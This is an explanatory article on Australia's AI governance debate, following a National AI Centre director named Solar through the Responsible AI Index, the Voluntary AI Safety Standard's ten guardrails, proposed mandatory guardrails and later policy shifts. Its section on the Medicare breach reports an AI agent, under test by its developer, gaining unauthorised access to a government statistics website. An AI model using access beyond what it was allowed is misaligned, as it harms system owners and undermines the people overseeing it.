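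The size of the gap depends on which statements and practices are compared. In 2025, 58% of respondents were highly confident that people could step in when their AI went wrong. Fifth Quadrant compared this with the 23% that had "specific oversight and control measures", a gap of 35 percentage points. In the same survey, 37% had mechanisms for people to intervene in AI decisions, which matches the confidence statement more closely and reduces the gap to 21 points. Either gap supports the centre's view that businesses needed practical help.

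The index also gives some support to Solar's concern about smaller firms. In 2025, organisations with 20 to 99 employees scored 40 and those with 1,000 or more scored 47. In 2022, when the score relied mostly on self-rating, smaller companies scored highest. The survey excludes businesses with fewer than 20 employees, so it can't show whether the network helped the smallest firms.

Even a clear improvement would have been hard to attribute to the network, because ChatGPT came out just after the 2022 fieldwork and AI use changed a great deal in the following years. The published results also don't separate organisations that joined the network or used its guidance from those that didn't. A fair test would have followed members and similar non-members from before the launch.

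### The network after 2024

The network continued after the centre moved to the industry department in July 2024. The National AI Centre's *About the network* lists seven pillars and ten partners, of which the Governance Institute is the new one. It points businesses to webinars, events, the index and an online self-assessment tool.

Nearly 250 organisations have completed the self-assessment, with an average score of 44. Fifth Quadrant's *Most Australian AI has no safety net* argued that this score fairly reflects the national picture because it nearly matches the index's 43. But the similarity may be a coincidence, since these organisations chose to take part and their answers differ a good deal from the survey's. For example, 53% had engaged their leaders on responsible AI, compared with 28% in the 2025 index.

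The centre has since published more of its own guidance. In October 2025 it replaced the ten guardrails of the Voluntary AI Safety Standard with the Guidance for AI Adoption, developed with CSIRO, which sets out six essential practices. For a small business owner, six practices are closer to the simplification Solar had promised than a list of 18 documents.

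## Solar and Australia's debate over AI safety rules

Australian businesses don't have to follow the six practices in the Guidance for AI Adoption, and they didn't have to follow the Voluntary AI Safety Standard that preceded them. For much of Solar's time at the National AI Centre, the government was deciding whether to make similar practices mandatory. Solar said little publicly about that decision. Her best-documented remarks on how to control AI came in early 2023, probably before the government opened its first consultation on the subject.

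### Guidance, standards and binding law

A business faces no penalty for ignoring guidance. A technical standard such as ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements that an outside auditor can check, but it is also optional unless a law or contract makes it mandatory. A court or regulator can impose penalties on a business that breaks a binding law.

Despite its name, the Voluntary AI Safety Standard is guidance. The National AI Centre developed it, and the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Voluntary AI Safety Standard* (2024) states that it does not aim to create new legal obligations. Many of its instructions still use the word "must", which in context means that an organisation has to do something to follow the standard, not that the law requires it.

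Businesses that use AI already have legal duties. A company whose chatbot misleads customers may breach consumer law, and one whose hiring software shuts out older applicants may breach discrimination law. But these laws are often enforced only after someone has been harmed. Much of the Australian debate was about whether to add duties that apply earlier, such as testing a risky system before anyone uses it.

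### Solar on the call for a pause

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit, published an open letter that asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. When Macdonald asked Solar whether the world might agree on a charter for AI, she said she didn't have the answer and brought up a letter, apparently this one. "I don't know how practical or reasonable the suggestion of a pause is", she said, but she valued the attention the letter had drawn to "the need to go deeper into responsible AI". She wanted society to think about how to shape AI and what to use it for.

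Solar expressed doubt about a pause but didn't argue against one. She didn't discuss the dangers that the letter's signatories feared, such as people losing control of very capable systems, though she did say that people often asked her whether "terminators" were going to take over the world. She thought chatbots had improved the conversation because people could now try the technology and see its benefits and problems for themselves.

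Solar listed guidance, best practices and frameworks among the things society might want to put in place. She didn't mention laws, but a short spoken answer is poor evidence that she opposed them. Law was also one of the six pillars of her Responsible AI Network.

### The 2023 consultation

Husic opened the "Safe and Responsible AI in Australia" consultation on 1 June 2023. He called safe use of AI "a balancing act the whole world is grappling with", according to iTnews' *Gov starts to consider Australian AI regulation*. The government's discussion paper proposed a risk-based approach, in which rules get stricter as the possible harm increases. It described high-risk AI as having "systemic, irreversible or perpetual" impacts, with surgical robots and self-driving cars as examples. The paper also raised the question of how far Australia, a small economy that imports much of its technology,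 should match its trading partners' rules.

The consultation received more than 500 submissions before it closed on 4 August. The law firm HSF Kramer, which made one of them, read a sample and found general support for a risk-based approach but wide disagreement on the details, including how to define AI.

The Australian Government replied on 17 January 2024 with its *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response*, which reported broad agreement that voluntary commitments by companies were not enough for systems capable of causing harm. Industry groups mostly wanted to strengthen existing laws, while consumer groups and academics were more likely to want new ones. The government concluded that existing laws probably didn't do enough to prevent harm before it happened. It would consider mandatory safeguards for high-risk settings, where harm can be impossible to reverse,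 and leave low-risk uses largely alone. In the meantime, it would set up an expert advisory body and work with industry on a voluntary standard and on labels for AI-generated material.

CSIRO, which employed Solar at the time, made its own submission. HSF Kramer reported that CSIRO proposed seven non-regulatory measures, including a "national sandbox platform" where organisations could experiment with responsible AI. HSF Kramer's account doesn't connect these proposals to Solar personally.

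### What an organisation does under the standard

The department released the standard on 5 September 2024. It consists of ten "guardrails":

| Guardrail | What the organisation does |
|---|---|
| 1. Accountability | Names an overall owner for AI, writes a strategy, trains staff and publishes its process |
| 2. Risk management | Assesses the risks of each use and keeps reassessing them |
| 3. Data and security | Checks where data came from and how good it is, and protects the system from attack |
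| 4. Testing | Decides beforehand what counts as acceptable, tests against that, then monitors the system in use |
| 5. Human control | Makes sure a person can step in |
| 6. Disclosure | Tells people when AI makes decisions, talks to them or generates content |
| 7. Challenge | Gives people a way to contest how it uses AI and what results |
| 8. Supply chain | Shares information about data, models and systems with other organisations that need it |
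| 9. Records | Keeps a list of its AI systems and documents that an outsider could check |
| 10. Stakeholders | Finds out what affected people need, and looks for bias and barriers to access |

How much work this takes depends on the system. The department listed questions for judging risk, such as whether an AI decision has a legal or other significant effect on someone, and whether the system decides without meaningful human oversight. A "yes" means higher risk. This fits Solar's view that risk depends on the use, but the department said the type of system also matters. It considered a general-purpose system usually riskier than a narrow one doing the same task, because its behaviour is harder to predict.

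One of the standard's worked examples is ManufaxCo, a fictional manufacturer that wants to use AI to detect accidents in its warehouses. Before the full roll-out, the person accountable for the system asks a separate internal team to assess it. The team reads the design documents and the logs from a pilot, and finds that machines and their operators can create blind spots. ManufaxCo moves the cameras and schedules an audit for six months later. The AI model did not cause the blind spots, so its developer would have been unlikely to find them by testing the model alone.

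The Department of Industry, Science and Resources wrote the first version of the standard mainly for "deployers", organisations that use AI to provide a product or service, and left the more complex guidance for developers to a later version. Its *Introduction to the standard* explained that most Australian businesses using AI are deployers and that they had the greatest need for help. The voluntary guardrails include advice on buying AI, so a customer can write some of these duties into a supplier's contract and make them legally binding. A bank is more likely to be able to negotiate this than a small firm, which usually has to accept a large vendor's terms or go without the product.

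### The proposed binding duties

On the same day, the government released the *Proposals paper for introducing mandatory guardrails*, a plan for binding duties on high-risk AI. It also had ten guardrails, and the first nine closely matched those in the voluntary standard. The tenth replaced consulting stakeholders with a "conformity assessment", which an organisation would have to carry out to demonstrate and certify that it met the other guardrails.

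A company following the voluntary standard keeps records that someone could check, but years can pass without anyone checking them. The proposal would have required a company with a high-risk system to show that it complied.

The government offered three ways to make the duties law. It could add them to existing laws one by one, pass a framework law that would adapt the existing ones together, or write a separate Australian AI Act. Until then, the voluntary standard would give businesses an idea of "what future legislation may look like". APSCo Australia's *AI-Voluntary Standard released* (2024), a note for recruitment firms, called the standard a stopgap and said legislation was unlikely before early 2025.

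### Credit for the standard, and Solar's views on the rest

When Solar resigned, Husic credited her and her team with the standard, How reported. Stone & Chalk, her current employer, lists it among the policy instruments she developed. Neither Husic nor the company said which parts were her own work.

In its acknowledgements, the centre singles out Data61, the Human Technology Institute and the Gradient Institute for extensive help in creating the standard. It also thanks ten partners in the Responsible AI Network, including Choice, a consumer group that was not among the original nine. The competition regulator and the eSafety Commissioner were among those that reviewed a draft. Husic also called the standard Australia's first. It was the government's first safety standard of its kind, but it draws on the Australian edition of ISO/IEC 42001, which already existed.

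There is no known direct comment by Solar on the 2023 consultation, the mandatory guardrails or the Senate's 2024 inquiry into adopting AI. The International Association of Privacy Professionals lists her, under CSIRO, as a speaker on a 2022 panel called "Regulating AI — How Will the Future Be Governed?" and on another about practical risk management on 30 October 2024. The listing doesn't include her remarks from either panel. The website Policy Forum has a short biography of Solar as director of the CSIRO National Artificial Intelligence Centre, but no known article by her on the subject. She may have said more on a podcast or at an event.

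Solar's role in the voluntary standard doesn't show whether she wanted AI safety rules made law, since she could have seen the standard as a first step towards law or as a substitute for it. From July 2024 she worked in the department responsible for both documents, where her job was to carry out government policy whatever she thought of it.

### Whether voluntary measures work

Reset Tech Australia's *Response to the Safe and Responsible AI in Australia discussion paper* called voluntary and co-regulatory models "ineffective" and urged the government to avoid them. Co-regulation usually means an industry writes its own code and a regulator oversees it. Reset Tech also worried about who would decide which systems are high-risk. A company that classifies its own systems has a reason to avoid the high-risk label if it brings extra work. Reset Tech therefore wanted regulators or legislators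 to set strict criteria.

The Gradient Institute, although a partner in Solar's network, made a different objection. It said the 2023 discussion paper omitted the new public safety risks from "frontier" models, the most capable general-purpose systems. For ordinary uses, such as software that ranks job applicants, Gradient preferred to apply existing laws and update them where necessary. For frontier models, it wanted new, enforceable standards, international agreements, and a government body with technical experts.

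The government took up some of this in 2024. Good Ancestors, a policy group, wrote in *Mandatory Guardrails* that the government's proposals paper was a substantial advance on the 2023 paper because it acknowledged that AI could cause catastrophic harm, for example through weapons. Gradient Institute's *Australian Government releases mandatory AI guardrails paper and voluntary AI safety standard* says that the institute's chief executive, Bill Simpson-Young, sat on the temporary expert group that the government consulted about the proposals paper.

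Other network partners disagreed with each other. The UTS Human Technology Institute's *HTI Submission to the DISR Discussion Paper* called for an AI Commissioner, framework legislation and some self-regulation. The Australian Information Industry Association told the Senate inquiry that talk of AI's risks was feeding a climate of fear and that companies and workers were missing out (Dudley-Nicholson, *AI race being lost in climate of fear, inquiry told*). Solar had also complained about exaggerated fears, but she had complained about exaggerated hopes as well.

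*Comments to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources* (2024), from the US think tank ITIF, argued that the proposed mandatory guardrails responded more to public distrust of AI than to evidence of risk. ITIF wanted the government to set goals for each sector first, and to write rules that didn't single out AI when the same harm could happen without it. Canva, the Australian design software company, had asked in 2023 for definitions that matched those used in other countries.

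The Actuaries Institute raised a more practical objection in CEDA's *AI regulation in Australia*. AI systems can fail in unpredictable ways, and many change over time, so two trained people with the same information could reasonably disagree about how likely or serious a failure would be. If a law's duties depended on that judgement, two banks with identical software could end up with different obligations. Voluntary guidance has the same problem, because it relies on the same risk assessments and has no regulator to settle disagreements.

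The Australian Academy of Science was among the supporters of quick legislation. In *Artificial intelligence proposals find the middle ground*, it welcomed both 2024 documents and called for the "urgent introduction" of the mandatory guardrails.

### The case for starting with guidance

In *Best way to regulate AI*, the Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, argued against new rules except where existing ones fall short even after the government has clarified or extended them. It recommended comparing AI with the human alternative, which also carries risks. It also saw an advantage in letting other countries regulate first, because developers selling worldwide will have to meet those countries' rules anyway.

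Guidance also had practical advantages. The department could publish it without waiting for Parliament and replace it 13 months later. A badly worded paragraph does less damage in a guide than in a law. Solar's centre had also found on its listening tour that many businesses wanted to use AI well but didn't know how, and the threat of a fine wouldn't have taught them.

These arguments are convincing for a business that doesn't know what it should do, but not for one that knows and saves money by not doing it. They also depend on businesses reading the guidance and acting on it. The average score in the Responsible AI Index hardly changed between the 2024 and 2025 surveys, although the standard came out during that time. This comparison can't isolate the standard's effect, but it shows no quick improvement.

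Starting with guidance also made more sense in 2024, when a law seemed likely to follow and companies could use the standard to prepare for duties they expected to have soon. A year later, that reason had largely disappeared.

### The retreat from mandatory guardrails

The mandatory guardrails never became law. In December 2025, soon after the simpler Guidance for AI Adoption came out, the government released a National AI Plan without them. In *Interview with Kieran Gilbert, Sky News*, Gilbert asked Tim Ayres, Husic's successor and the Minister for Industry and Innovation, whether the government had taken a soft approach to avoid scaring off investment, and Ayres said it had not.

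The government also dropped its plan for a permanent advisory body of AI experts. *Australia's official plan for AI safety*, from the automated decision-making research centre ADM+S, noted that the National AI Plan emphasised data centres, telecommunications and training. On safety, the plan included an AI Safety Institute, which was still hiring staff, and some measures to make the public sector's use of AI more transparent.

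The plan relied on existing laws. Russ-Smith, Motsi-Omoijiade and Lazarus called this "false hope" in *Australia’s national plan says existing laws are enough to regulate AI*. The government had itself concluded in January 2024 that existing laws probably didn't prevent enough harm. It had since begun or promised some reforms, for example to privacy law, but had not introduced the general duties it had proposed for high-risk AI.

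In July 2026 the government changed course again and announced an Office of AI to coordinate its response to the technology, The Citizen reported in *Australia to create Office of AI to shape national artificial intelligence rules* (2026). The government also promised "Australian Standards for AI", which at that stage included protection for creative work and rules for data centres (Gupta, 2026, *New Australian Standards for AI promise creative protections and datacentre rules*).

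### The Medicare breach

On 18 June 2026 an AI agent run by OpenAI gained unauthorised access to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public website with figures on Australia's national health insurance scheme. OpenAI was testing the agent on a task about public spending on medicines. According to Mitchell's *Experts urge tighter AI controls after Medicare breach* (2026), the company said that the agent had reached aggregate statistics and file names, and that there was no indication it had reached anyone's personal details.

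OpenAI didn't tell the government until September. It apologised for the breach and its slow response. Emails and text messages revealed delays on the Australian side too, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

The Voluntary AI Safety Standard did little to address this kind of breach, which could have happened even if every business in Australia had followed all ten guardrails. The standard's first version was mainly for organisations that deploy AI, and no Australian organisation had deployed this agent. The developer was testing the agent, and the government agency only owned the website it got into. The case is closer to the Gradient Institute's 2023 complaint about frontier models, although the damage was small.

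Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", as reported in Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). On 10 November 2026 he announced a dedicated AI safety regulator and binding rules for frontier AI companies operating in Australia. ABC News reported in *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) that companies' main duties would be to keep security controls in place throughout a model's development and use, manage serious risks, and quickly report incidents such as "misaligned behavior", meaning behaviour that conflicts with the developers' intentions. The AI Safety Institute would carry out independent safety assessments.

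The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had commissioned after the breach. One was to consider reforming the criminal law, possibly by adding an offence for a company whose AI model causes harm that the company failed to take reasonable steps to prevent. It is unclear whether the June breach violated any existing law.

These "standards" would be law, unlike the standard Solar's team developed. But they would cover much less than the mandatory guardrails proposed in 2024, which would have applied to high-risk AI in general rather than just to frontier AI companies. A bank that scores loan applicants with an ordinary model would still have only existing laws and voluntary guidance to follow.

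The government has not published the full review or said how large the penalties would be. In September, The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) reported that new AI laws could start from 2027. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, has asked who will have the skills to test the models.

Solar is not known to have commented on the National AI Plan, the Medicare breach or the new regulator. When Stone & Chalk appointed her in March 2026, she called AI "both the greatest opportunity and the biggest challenge for technology companies today". She spoke about the infrastructure, talent and support that start-ups need to compete globally, but didn't mention regulation.
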